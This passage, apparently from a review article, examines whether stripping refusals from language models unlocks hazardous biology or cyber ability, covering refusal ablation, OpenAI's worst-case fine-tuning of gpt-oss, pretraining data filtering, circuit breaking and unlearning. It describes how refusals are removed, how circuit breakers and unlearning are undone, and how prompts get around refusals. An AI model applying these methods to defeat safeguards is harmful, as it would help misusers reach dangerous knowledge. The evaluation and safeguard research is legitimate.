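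The finding that accuracy did not rise is based only on WMDP-Bio, so objections to multiplying accuracy by compliance don't affect it. The product of the two is a much rougher measure, and it doesn't account for whether a person could have found the same answers elsewhere.

The score multiplies the compliance rate on open-ended requests about weapons by the accuracy on milder multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product will be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than WMDP-Bio ones. Writing an answer is also harder than picking one from a list, which also makes the product too high. Their two accounts differ on how far the question sets overlap. According to the full study, a language model wrote the requests from a list of topics, but according to their summary, the requests are reworded WMDP-Bio questions.

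The choice of requests can greatly change the measured compliance rate. The released Llama-3.3 70B complied with 18% of the 283 requests in the FAR.AI study, but Marshall and colleagues found that it refused fewer than 30% of theirs, so it answered more than 70%. Some of this difference is expected, because Marshall and colleagues judged replies differently and 149 of their requests concern legitimate research that someone could misuse. Still, multiplying the model's WMDP-Bio accuracy of 82% by these compliance rates gives an effective dangerous capability of 0.15 in the first case and more than 0.57 in the second.

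Multiplying the two scores also assumes that compliance and accuracy are independent, meaning that a model would be equally accurate on the requests it answers and those it refuses. Suppose a model complies with 50 of 100 requests and could answer 60 of the 100 correctly. Multiplying the scores gives 30 correct answers. The true number would be 50 if the model could correctly answer every request it complies with, but only 10 if it could correctly answer every request it refuses.

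This assumption can introduce more error when a model refuses more requests. If both scores came from the same questions, the true figure for the ablated Llama-3.1 8B, with 98% compliance and 74% accuracy, would lie between 72% and 74%. The range is narrow because so few refusals remain. For the released Llama-3.1 70B, which complied with only 39% of requests, the range would be 22% to 39%. Epifantsev and colleagues found no link between refusal and multiple-choice accuracy in two small models, which gives the assumption some support.

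A more basic limitation is that nobody checked whether the replies to the dangerous requests were correct. The automated judge assessed only whether a model had complied, so a confident invention could count the same as an accurate explanation. Dombrowski and colleagues deliberately published no answers to the requests, and the classifier that screened the requests rated how harmful each one was, not whether it had a sound answer. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their work. They describe the share of requests that a model answers as an upper limit on the information someone could obtain, and they plan to score answer quality in later work.

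Reflection AI's test of advanced biology avoids both the mismatch and the independence assumption because it scores the same written replies for refusal and correctness. Three language models vote on whether each reply is correct, using an expert-written explanation and marking guide, and a separate model identifies refusals. Beam answered 95.1% of the questions and was correct on 39.8% of those it answered. Multiplying these rates gives about 37.8%, which matches its overall score of 37.9% apart from rounding. This calculation is valid when accuracy is measured only on replies in which the model complied. However, the questions test expertise and were not written as dangerous requests, and Reflection AI reports no results for a version of Beam without refusals.

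### Code models whose answers researchers could check

When a model writes computer code, researchers can check whether it did what the prompt asked by inspecting the program. Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) did this in *Willing but Unable* to separate refusal from ability in three Qwen-2.5 code-writing models, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

The researchers took 70 programs without a common security flaw and asked each model to rewrite them to include it. Twenty were fairly long web applications and 50 were short extracts. They gave the original and ablated versions of each model identical prompts and ran everything three times, for 1,260 attempts. Three automatic tools checked for the flaw, and two of the researchers then examined every program flagged by at least one tool.

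| Model and task | Refused, original | Succeeded, original | Refused, ablated | Succeeded, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, long programs | 0% | 31.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% |
| 3B, short programs | 6.7% | 50.0% | 0% | 48.0% |
| 7B, long programs | 73.3% | 21.7% | 0% | 90.0% |
| 7B, short programs | 4.7% | 94.0% | 0% | 89.3% |
| 14B, long programs | 100% | 0% | 0% | 88.3% |
| 14B, short programs | 100% | 0% | 0% | 96.7% |

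The largest original model, with 14 billion parameters, never succeeded because it refused every request. Its success rate alone would therefore make it look like the least capable model. Without its refusals, it had the highest success rate on the short programs and roughly matched the 7-billion-parameter model on the long ones.

The 3-billion-parameter model almost never refused, but it could not do the tasks reliably. After ablation, its success rate fell slightly on both tasks, though the drops could be due to chance. The researchers found that in its failed attempts, the model often copied the safe program and only added a comment about the requested change, or altered the wrong part. Carleo and colleagues conclude that refusal removal only unlocks ability that a model already has.

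The 7-billion-parameter model provides the most direct evidence that the ability existed before ablation. On the long programs, the original model answered 16 of 60 requests and succeeded in 13 of those, or 81%. The ablated version answered all 60 and succeeded in 90%. Because the original gave so few answers, the difference could easily be due to chance. The original 14-billion-parameter model never answered, so the same comparison isn't possible. The inference that its ability also predates ablation rests on the smaller model's results and on the fact that ablation adds no training material.

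The results match those of the FAR.AI study, and they come from checking the requested work itself. But they cover one kind of flaw, one programming language and one family of models, and Carleo and colleagues call their work a preliminary feasibility study. They ran compressed copies of the models to suit an ordinary laptop, which may have reduced the smallest model's performance most. They also adjusted the ablation to each model's size, so the ablated versions differed in more than size. Any introduction to the subject explains this flaw, so a high success rate on it is weak evidence about specialist knowledge that is rare in a model's training text, as much of advanced virology probably is.

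## OpenAI's gpt-oss: removing refusals compared with training for biology

In the experiments above, removing a model's refusals left its biology scores roughly unchanged. None of those experiments also tried to teach a model biology, so they don't compare refusal removal with a deliberate attempt to add knowledge. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company made one version that no longer refused and another that they also trained to be as capable as possible in biology.

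### Two modified versions and the attacker they represent

gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters and handles only text. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology, meaning that it would give novices meaningful help towards known biological threats. It also examines whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology.

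Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train the finished model much further. OpenAI simulated the attacker using its most effective internal methods. Assembling some of the data probably took more expertise than a novice has, so the researchers consider the results closer to an upper limit on what a novice could get from the model.

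The first version is an uncensored fine-tune, made more carefully than most. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to comply with requests that it had earlier taught the model to refuse. Wallace and colleagues found that such training could reduce refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% while preserving scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

For the second version, OpenAI added specialist biology data and practice in using a web browser. The released gpt-oss could already browse, but OpenAI wanted to improve this ability because browsing had substantially raised its models' scores on biology tests in earlier work. The second version was trained for compliance and biology in the same run, so its improvement over the released model reflects both, and only a comparison with the first version can separate their effects.

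METR (2025), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss. It asked the company to report refusal rates before and after fine-tuning and to say which failures came from refusal and which from a lack of ability. Several graphs in the published study show results for a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had changed only by removing its refusals.

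### The test that the released model refused

OpenAI wrote one of its four main biology tests with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy experienced with dangerous biological agents in national security work. The test, Gryphon Free Response, asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. A language model marks the answers against detailed guides, and OpenAI checked the model's marking against a biosecurity expert's judgement. Human experts score roughly 20% on the test.

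The released gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. By the end of the biology training, it had passed the expert score, so a graph of the training run looks like rapid learning.

The released model scored zero because it refused every question. It therefore has no answers to compare with those of the modified versions, and the only useful comparison is between those two. Suppose, with invented figures, that the released model scores 0%, the version without refusals 30% and the biology-trained version 34%. Removing refusals then accounts for 30 of the 34 points, and at most four could come from newly learned biology.

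OpenAI's description of the results suggests that removing refusals was enough to make most of the ability available. OpenAI reports that all the versions of gpt-oss without refusals seemed able to bring together relevant information on every stage the test covers, as did the open-weight competitors it tested.

The gpt-oss versions could browse the web during this test, so a correct answer might have come from a web page rather than from the model's weights. The score after refusal removal therefore measures what the model can produce with a browser when it doesn't refuse, and it probably overstates what the weights alone contained. This difference matters a good deal for measuring the model's own knowledge, but it may not matter much to someone worried about misuse, since an attacker can also give a model a browser.

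### Tests that the released model already answered

Wallace and colleagues saw substantial refusals only on Gryphon Free Response. The other three main tests use milder questions, and OpenAI confirmed that the model never refused on one of them, ProtocolQA. Any large rise in scores on these three tests needs an explanation other than a greater willingness to answer.

Each ProtocolQA question gives a published laboratory procedure with a serious error introduced, describes the failed result and asks how to fix the procedure. TroubleshootingBench is similar, but its procedures are ones that scientists have used themselves and that are not available online. The Tacit Knowledge test is multiple choice and covers things that few people know unless they work in the field or have tried the procedure.

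| Test | Format | Expert scores | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | All between 63% and 80% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 short written answers | 42% (median), 54% (upper baseline) | All below 42% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 52 short written answers | 36.4% (80th percentile) | All below 36.4% |

The consensus score on the Tacit Knowledge test uses the experts' most common answer to each question. OpenAI's model card also calls the 54% for ProtocolQA a consensus score, but OpenAI's study calls it the 80th percentile of individual experts.

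On the Tacit Knowledge test, every model scored above 63% and none passed 80%, so the biology-trained version gained less than 17 points over the released model. On the two procedure tests, the biology-trained version stayed below the experts, even though OpenAI had aimed some of the training at finding errors in procedures, which early experiments had shown was the skill furthest from expert level.

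Wallace and colleagues report that the model improved substantially on many biology tests during the training run, and they attribute this partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater ability in biology. That greater ability is the best candidate for a knowledge gain in any of the experiments so far. However, OpenAI had deliberately added specialist material to this run, and nothing in the study suggests that removing refusals would have had the same effect.

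On TroubleshootingBench, both the original gpt-oss and the biology-trained version scored significantly higher than the competing open-weight models, so gpt-oss was already ahead before OpenAI trained it for biology. The benchmark has only 52 questions, each worth about two percentage points, so a small further gain from that training would be hard to detect.

### How much browsing may explain

Elsewhere in the study, Wallace and colleagues write that most of the improvement came from refusal removal and the browsing tool. Refusal removal can have contributed little on tests that the model already answered, so browsing is the most likely main cause of the improvement on those tests. But their statement covers the biology tests as a group, so a single test could be an exception.

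A model that searches better has gained a skill that an attacker could use, but the biological facts it finds are on the web, where the original model could also have found them with its browser. OpenAI blocked certain websites during some tests and looked for signs of cheating, which makes it less likely that the model copied the answers. The model could still have looked up background facts that it didn't know. A direct check would be to compare the scores of the biology-trained version and the original with browsing switched off for both. The discussion of the results doesn't include that comparison.

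OpenAI's parallel work on cybersecurity is a rough control for the effects of refusal removal and browsing. The released gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tests, so removing refusals could not reveal any hidden ability. According to an automated classifier, the specially trained model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. With little or no help from either, specialist training raised the score on professional-level challenges slightly, within the margin of error.

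That pattern fits the explanation for biology, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the cybersecurity failures to general weaknesses such as poor time management, which more specialist knowledge would not fix. Biology questions depend more on facts, so specialist data could help more there.

OpenAI also tried to improve the model's scores by asking it each question several times and taking the most common answer. This didn't help on the Tacit Knowledge test or on troubleshooting, which suggests that random slips weren't limiting its scores. It doesn't rule out knowledge that is hard to bring out, because this method discards correct answers that the model gives only rarely.

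### Comparisons with o3 and other open-weight models

OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, its own closed model, which it had judged to be below "High" capability. To make the biology comparison fair, the researchers used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. The biology-trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on the Tacit Knowledge test and lower on the other main tests, but in the model card, o3 scored higher on the Tacit Knowledge test too. The discrepancy may be because the study tested a near-final copy of gpt-oss, and a one-point difference is too small to rank the two models anyway.

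Scoring below o3 offers only limited reassurance, because METR describes o3 as close to the "High" threshold. It had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and missed only on ProtocolQA, so that test was especially important to the verdict on gpt-oss. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models after METR asked for further checks.

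The biology-trained gpt-oss was generally more capable than its open-weight competitors, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, though often only slightly. It was comparable to Kimi K2 on the Tacit Knowledge test and slightly better than DeepSeek on ProtocolQA. On Gryphon Free Response, its score was statistically indistinguishable from those of all three.

OpenAI did not treat the competing models equally. It gave none of them the biology training, and they had no browser on Gryphon Free Response. They also refused some of the questions on that test. OpenAI adds in a later web edition of the model card that it used prompts designed to get around those refusals, but a model may answer less well under such a prompt than after proper refusal removal.

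Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimate the worst that the competing open-weight models could do, since those models did not get the extra training that gpt-oss did. A competitor that matches gpt-oss without this training would probably do even better with it, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss adds to the models already available. For the same reason, the results are a poor guide to how dangerous open-weight models as a group had become by August 2025.

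### SecureBio's tests

OpenAI also engaged SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks from new technology. SecureBio's automated tests covered work with particular pathogens, basic molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting and knowledge that only a few experts have. The virology test used 101 text-only questions from the Virology Capabilities Test.

On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The molecular biology test has 200 questions and the test of rare knowledge has 70. A difference of three to five points would be within the margin of error on a single test of either size, but it is less likely to be due to chance when averaged over four tests. OpenAI also says that the browsing setup for DeepSeek introduced some uncertainty.

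Besides question sets, SecureBio gave the models longer design problems and tasks for automated agents, and its staff probed the models by hand. Overall, it judged the fine-tuned gpt-oss to be generally better than DeepSeek but below OpenAI's o3 models in reliability and depth. The gap with o3 was clearer in this wider assessment than in the average of the four automated tests. A model can match another on short questions and still be less reliable over a long piece of work, which is probably closer to what a misuser would need.

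### Halving some of the biology data

OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned during pretraining. It reused filters from an earlier model to remove hazardous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material, and it roughly halved several biology datasets. If those cuts removed much useful biology, gpt-oss should do worse on biology tests than its general ability would predict.

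Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose pretraining had not included the same reduction in biology data. The two are similar in general ability, with gpt-oss-120b scoring 80.1% and o4-mini 81.4% on the hardest part of GPQA without tools. The researchers used the same method to train both models to stop refusing, then ran both on biology tests. The models performed similarly, so gpt-oss showed no obvious deficit from having seen less biology.

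Wallace and colleagues conclude that reducing the biology data did not easily make the model safer. They add that attackers might not gain quickly from training gpt-oss on more biology text either, since a model that had seen the full amount was no better.

The second lesson needs care because halving a dataset is a mild change. Textbooks and papers repeat the same facts, so the remaining half can still contain most of them. The experiment provides little evidence about documents that the CBRN filters removed completely, so stricter filtering needs separate experiments. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that restoring those documents could raise the model's capabilities more than their own training did.

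The two models may also differ in other ways. OpenAI reports that, without browsing, gpt-oss-120b correctly answered 16.8% of SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions on many subjects, while o4-mini answered 23.4%, so gpt-oss appears to hold fewer obscure facts in general. If the models could browse during the biology comparison, as they could on Gryphon Free Response, gpt-oss may have looked up facts that o4-mini had retained from training. Their scores would then be similar despite a real difference in knowledge.

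### A developer assessing its own release

OpenAI designed the attack, ran most of the tests, set the threshold and decided whether the model had crossed it. It also had a commercial interest in releasing the model. But it did more than publish a refusal rate, and it asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to examine its methods, though those checks were also limited.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required it to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. OpenAI asked METR to remove one reference to an unpublished draft, and METR says this didn't change its conclusions. Only recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days were in scope. The early results and transcripts METR saw came from o4-mini, because OpenAI had not yet run the experiments on gpt-oss. METR later read the published study, but it did not assess the model's overall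 capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

The three reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22 and labelled six of them urgent. It considers five of the urgent ones implemented and the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for "High" capability, including which expert scores a model would have to beat, only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had set them. Outsiders can see that the fine-tuned model beat experts on one main test and lost to them on others, but they can't check how OpenAI used those results to decide whether the model had reached "High" capability.

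A reviewer also proposed estimating what someone could achieve by using a closed model wherever it answers and an open-weight model wherever the closed one refuses. OpenAI rejected the suggestion, saying that its closed models already answered almost all of the test questions, so the estimate would reveal little about real malicious tasks. That is a fair objection to using these tests, but it leaves unmeasured how much a weaker model that doesn't refuse would help someone who already has access to a stronger, more cautious one.

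METR also notes that its review did not cover an organisation with more resources than the assumed attacker, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. A later attacker would gain the added ability without paying for the retraining.

Ryan Greenblatt was less sure of the verdict than OpenAI. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, he guessed that there was about a 25% chance that the model would in retrospect fit the "High" description, and a 35% chance that o3 would. He thought the release would probably save lives on balance over the longer term but would also cause substantial deaths from bioterrorism in expectation. These are personal estimates, but they show that the published evidence left much room for judgement.

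### The release decision and later testing

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" capability in biology even after the additional training. The company also concluded that the release was unlikely to advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models significantly, because on most tests another open-weight model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly so. Wallace and colleagues state that the findings contributed to the decision to release.

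The answer to the second question depended on timing. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main competitor, but Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing. OpenAI added them and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. If it had finished a few weeks earlier, gpt-oss would have looked like a larger step.

Newer models have since overtaken all the models in the comparison. In Reflection AI's 2026 results, the best open-weight model scored far above experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added little to the models available in August 2025 and found that extra training left it below "High" capability, but neither result carries over to a stronger model released today. They warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large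 change. They recommend judging absolute risk as well as the difference from existing models.

At least some closed models are still tested in a version without refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a launch candidate of that OpenAI model and a "railfree" copy, which has no learned refusals. Such copies have become more useful as models have started refusing milder questions. SecureBio reports that Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 refused 35% to 90% of its questions on pathogens and molecular biology, yet scored higher than a newer model on the questions they answered.

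The case for such tests is stronger for open-weight models because users can remove the refusals themselves. Reflection AI published no such results for Beam, but one example doesn't show how common OpenAI's approach has become among other developers of open-weight models.

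## Models trained without hazardous biology

Refusal removal exposes what a model learned in pretraining, so it should expose very little hazardous biology in a model that never learned any. OpenAI removed some biology data from gpt-oss's training, but too little to test this idea. *Deep Ignorance*, a study from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, went much further. It trained language models from scratch, with and without documents on hazardous biology, and then tried to restore the missing knowledge.

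The models trained without hazardous biology were never taught to refuse, so there were no refusals to remove. The researchers instead tested them by training them further on biology papers. This is a harsher test than refusal removal because it adds new information as well as bringing out what a model already contains.

### Filtering the text before training

*Data filtering* means leaving hazardous material out of the text that a model first learns from. In this study, the researchers built a two-stage automatic filter for a pretraining collection of about 410 million documents. The first stage searched each document for 6,178 specialist terms, which a language model had drawn from papers on the subjects that WMDP-Bio covers. Documents with at least two of these terms went to the second stage, where a small classifier judged whether the text as a whole dealt with those subjects.

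The word list is crude and includes ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies". In a trial on a mixture of papers and web pages, it flagged 98% of the documents on the target subjects, but fewer than half of the flagged documents were on those subjects.

The "strong" filter used only the word list and deleted every document it flagged, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a shorter final stage of training that used more scientific text. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining, but in the final stage it kept flagged documents that the classifier classified as harmless, so it removed only 5.0% of the documents in that stage. Even the most elaborate version of the filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

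The researchers trained one unfiltered model and one model for each filter, all with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models trained on a little of their text more than once to replace what the filters had removed.

### Scores on hazardous biology and general ability

The study used two versions of WMDP-Bio. One is a reduced set of 868 multiple-choice questions that excludes those answerable from the options alone. The other is a completion test of 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The researchers calculated how probable each answer was as a continuation of the question, adjusted for its length, and took the most probable as the model's answer. Random guessing gives 25% on both tests.

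| Model | Multiple choice | Completion | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the completion test, both filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Their multiple-choice scores were well below the unfiltered model's but still nine or ten percentage points above chance, perhaps because ordinary biology is enough to rule out some options. On the full WMDP-Bio test, always choosing the longest option would score 46%, so the strongly filtered model's score of 39.9% is not strong evidence of biological knowledge.

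Filtering might also have removed quiz-like text and left the models unfamiliar with the format. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on about 99,000 ordinary multiple-choice questions, after removing any that the word list flagged. Both models gained about two points, so the gap of nearly ten points remained. The filtered model's low score therefore comes more from missing knowledge than from unfamiliarity with the format.

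The general tests cover academic subjects, physical common sense, reading and everyday situations. The strongly filtered model's average fell by half a point. The weakly filtered model's average rose, but almost all of the rise came from one test, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. The rise is therefore poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

The unfiltered model did not know much hazardous biology either. The researchers trained it only until it passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, and spent the rest of their budget on other experiments. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, scores 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions and 46.3% on the completion test. The unfiltered model scored only about 11 points above chance on the completion test, so the study can't show whether filtering would keep a much stronger model near chance.

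*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) provides some evidence on larger models, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford removed medical material from the training text and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Filtering had more effect as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model could match the filtered one on medical text using about a thirtieth of the compute if the filter removed whole documents, and less than a seven-thousandth if it removed individual words and word fragments.

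Models can learn from short fragments of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from occasional French quotations. A model may likewise learn facts about biology from fragments that remain after a developer removes the most obvious sources.

### Further training on biology papers

*Deep Ignorance* then trained its models on up to 305 million tokens of scientific papers on the subjects WMDP-Bio covers. The papers included some that the test's makers had used to write its questions, which should have made it easier to raise the scores.

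For comparison, they applied *circuit breaking*, a safeguard developers add after pretraining, to the unfiltered model. It trains a model to scramble its internal signals when a chosen subject comes up. Before any further training, circuit breaking looked about as good as filtering, with slightly lower scores on multiple choice and slightly higher ones on the completion test.

The filtered models resisted further training better than any model that relied on circuit breaking alone. *Deep Ignorance* reports that they resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and outperformed safeguards added after training by more than a factor of ten. Other researchers have consistently undone such safeguards within several hundred steps.

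The contrast was even clearer after training on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Articles on unrelated subjects could hardly have taught a model specialist virology, so the model with circuit breaking must already have had that knowledge.

Further training can overcome this resistance. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report that recovering the lost performance in the same experiment takes up to 305 million tokens. They estimate that one such training run would cost about $50 in computing for someone who already had suitable data.

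*Deep Ignorance* accepts that 300 million tokens is not a large amount and that anyone able to train a model for 100 steps could probably continue for thousands more. It argues that obtaining good data is harder. WMDP's datasets and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000, and they cover fairly harmless material. Truly dangerous material would probably require scarcer expertise. Data collection is therefore a plausible obstacle, but its size is unknown because nobody knows how much of this material an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

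If a filtered model learns hazardous biology this way, it gains that knowledge from the papers, not from refusal removal.

### Information supplied in the model's context

A filtered model may still be able to use facts in its *context*, the text available to it while it writes an answer, such as documents the user pastes in and pages a search tool retrieves.

To test this, the researchers had another language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Filtering had kept the facts out of the models without affecting their ability to read and use them.

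Combining filtering with circuit breaking helped, because the models then tended to fail even when the answer was in their context. But no combination of safeguards held up when the models were trained further on biology papers and then given the abstract along with the questions.

*Deep Ignorance* argues that this kind of attack may offer limited uplift, since someone with a search tool could read the passage without the model. This argument is convincing when a single abstract answers the question, but less convincing when the hard part is finding, understanding or combining the right sources, which is what people use chat models for.

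Refusals still matter in a model trained without hazardous biology. Removing them does not give the model the missing knowledge, but it will then explain a supplied passage that it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

Filtering also appears to have little effect on a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests. The researchers tested two models with 1.7 billion parameters from another team, one of them trained on text without toxic and harmful content. After further training on examples of compliance, the filtered model scored 0.56 or 0.57 for complying with harmful requests, depending on the training method, and the unfiltered one scored 0.55 or 0.54. The researchers suspect that a model has to see specific documents to learn a fact, while a tendency to comply does not depend on precise knowledge. They caution that the models were small, but the result is consistent with the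 separation between willingness and knowledge in the earlier experiments.

### Knowledge hidden by unlearning

*Unlearning* is an attempt to remove knowledge from a model after pretraining, and researchers often count circuit breaking as a form of it. An unlearned model can score as low on a biology test as a filtered model, which never learned the material, but the unlearned model may still hold it in a form that ordinary questions don't bring out.

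*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives a precise way to distinguish removed information from information a model retains but does not state. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning had removed that year from a model, its weights would not differ predictably had the correct year been 1949. If the weights still depend on the correct year, they still contain the information, even if the model never states it.

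Deeb and Roger devised an indirect test of whether unlearning removes information from a model's weights. They collected facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of separate events in the twentieth century. They applied unlearning to all of them, retrained the model on some and tested it on the rest. Since the year of one event does not reveal the year of another, any improvement on the facts left out of retraining must come from information still in the weights.

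Accuracy on the untaught facts returned to at least 88% of its original level with each of the three unlearning methods tested. This held for facts from pretraining, where unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact. One of the collections was a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed, so the result is not confined to dates. Most of the experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and results with other models were similar.

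Doshi and Stickland (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* after testing two unlearning methods on WMDP and their own biology test. Training on unrelated data almost fully restored performance. Even without training, rephrasing the questions or showing the model a few worked examples sometimes raised accuracy more than tenfold.

### Why recovery can look like learning

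Suppose a model scores 72% on a biology test. Its developer applies unlearning before release, and the released model still answers every question but scores 27%. Someone then fine-tunes it to stop refusing, and it scores 70% on the same questions. The fine-tune has only recovered knowledge that the developer had hidden, though it would look like a large knowledge gain to someone who didn't know the original score.

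The right comparison is with the model before unlearning. Outsiders often lack that version because a developer who uses unlearning as a safeguard has good reason not to publish it. They can still train the unlearned model on unrelated text, or on facts that give no clue to the ones in the test. If the score also rises after either kind of training, that suggests recovery.

Training directly on the tested subject is less informative because it can both restore old knowledge and teach new facts. Deeb and Roger point out that the speed of relearning doesn't distinguish the two either, since there is no reliable standard for how quickly a model should learn something it has never known. A filtered model of the same size and design can provide that standard, and *Deep Ignorance* offers one for its own family of models.

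Training a model on false information can raise its score on a biology test. *Deep Ignorance* describes an attempt to make filtered models even harder to teach by training them on biology papers in which correct details had been replaced with errors. This often raised their scores on hazardous biology instead, which the researchers had not expected. They suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the test. Training on text that merely sounds biological might raise an uncensored fine-tune's score in the same way, so a higher score may not mean that it knows more biology.

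### Filtering in protein language models

Developers also filter the training data for models that work on biological sequences instead of ordinary language. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters in strings where each letter stands for an amino acid, a building block of proteins.

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues published a study of protein language models based on ESM-2, a widely used design. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They then tested how well each model filled in hidden amino acids, predicted the effects of mutations and predicted which distant parts of a protein's sequence touch when it folds.

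Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and had little effect on other proteins. The gap on viral proteins widened with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation with laboratory measurements of viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. For non-viral proteins, both versions improved by about 0.23.

When Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models on the excluded proteins, models of every size regained nearly all of the lost performance. The filtered models had never seen those proteins, so this was learning rather than recovery of hidden knowledge.

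The cost of restoring performance grew with model size. On the hidden-amino-acid test, computing for the 3-billion-parameter model cost between $47 and $79. At the same computing price, the 650-million-parameter model would cost about $14 and the 150-million-parameter model little more than $1. The whole increase between the two largest models could be due to the larger model needing more computation per token. The study measured the largest model at only a few points, so it can't show whether that model also needed more data.

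Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of the original training data needed for recovery grew with model size. They note that this contradicts Rathi and Radford's earlier finding on text models. Nobody can yet say with confidence how hard it would be to reverse filtering in a very large model of either kind.

Another of their experiments shows how the choice of comparison can exaggerate recovery. They trained the filtered 3-billion-parameter model to predict laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead, so the training had not replaced the missing viral data.

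The averages for viral proteins depend heavily on retroviruses, which accounted for about 78% of the loss on the hidden-amino-acid test in one version of the largest model, counting only virus families with enough test sequences. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences between sizes are less certain. They warn that their tests measure performance on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

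Their main advantage over related work is that they trained an unfiltered model of each size for comparison. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examines the same safeguard in Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals and plants) from its training data. It compares Evo 2 before and after further training. Without an unfiltered Evo 2, this comparison can show whether the model improved but not how much of the lost ability it regained.

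### Why sequence models may differ from chat models

The protein results do not show that filtering in a chat model would be as easy to reverse. Most of the relevant protein data is public and already labelled by organism, so developers and outsiders can both identify which data to exclude or put back. For this reason, Maiwald and colleagues leave the cost of finding and preparing the sequences out of their estimate, but they caution that omitting it may not be reasonable for other kinds of data. Hazardous knowledge in ordinary language is harder to gather because it is scattered across papers, lectures, news articles and exam questions, and some of it may never have been written down.

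A protein model's tests are also closer to its training than a chat model's are. The model learns by filling in hidden amino acids, and researchers judge it partly on the same task, so training on more sequences of the right kind should directly improve its score. A chat model has to interpret a question, combine facts from different sources and explain them. Extra training on papers might improve its recall without making it much better at the rest.

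A model like ESM-2 has no refusals to remove either. It fills in sequences rather than conversing, so its developers cannot rely on teaching it to decline requests. The usual safeguard for biological models is instead to leave data out of training. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that this filtering must be combined with controls on access to the models or the data. When they excluded only some groups of viruses, performance fell mainly on those groups, which suggests that a model needs data from a virus family to perform well on it. Restricting access to such data could therefore keep filtering effective for longer, although it would not affect copies of the data that people already have.

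## Community uncensored models: how many there are, how willing and how reliable

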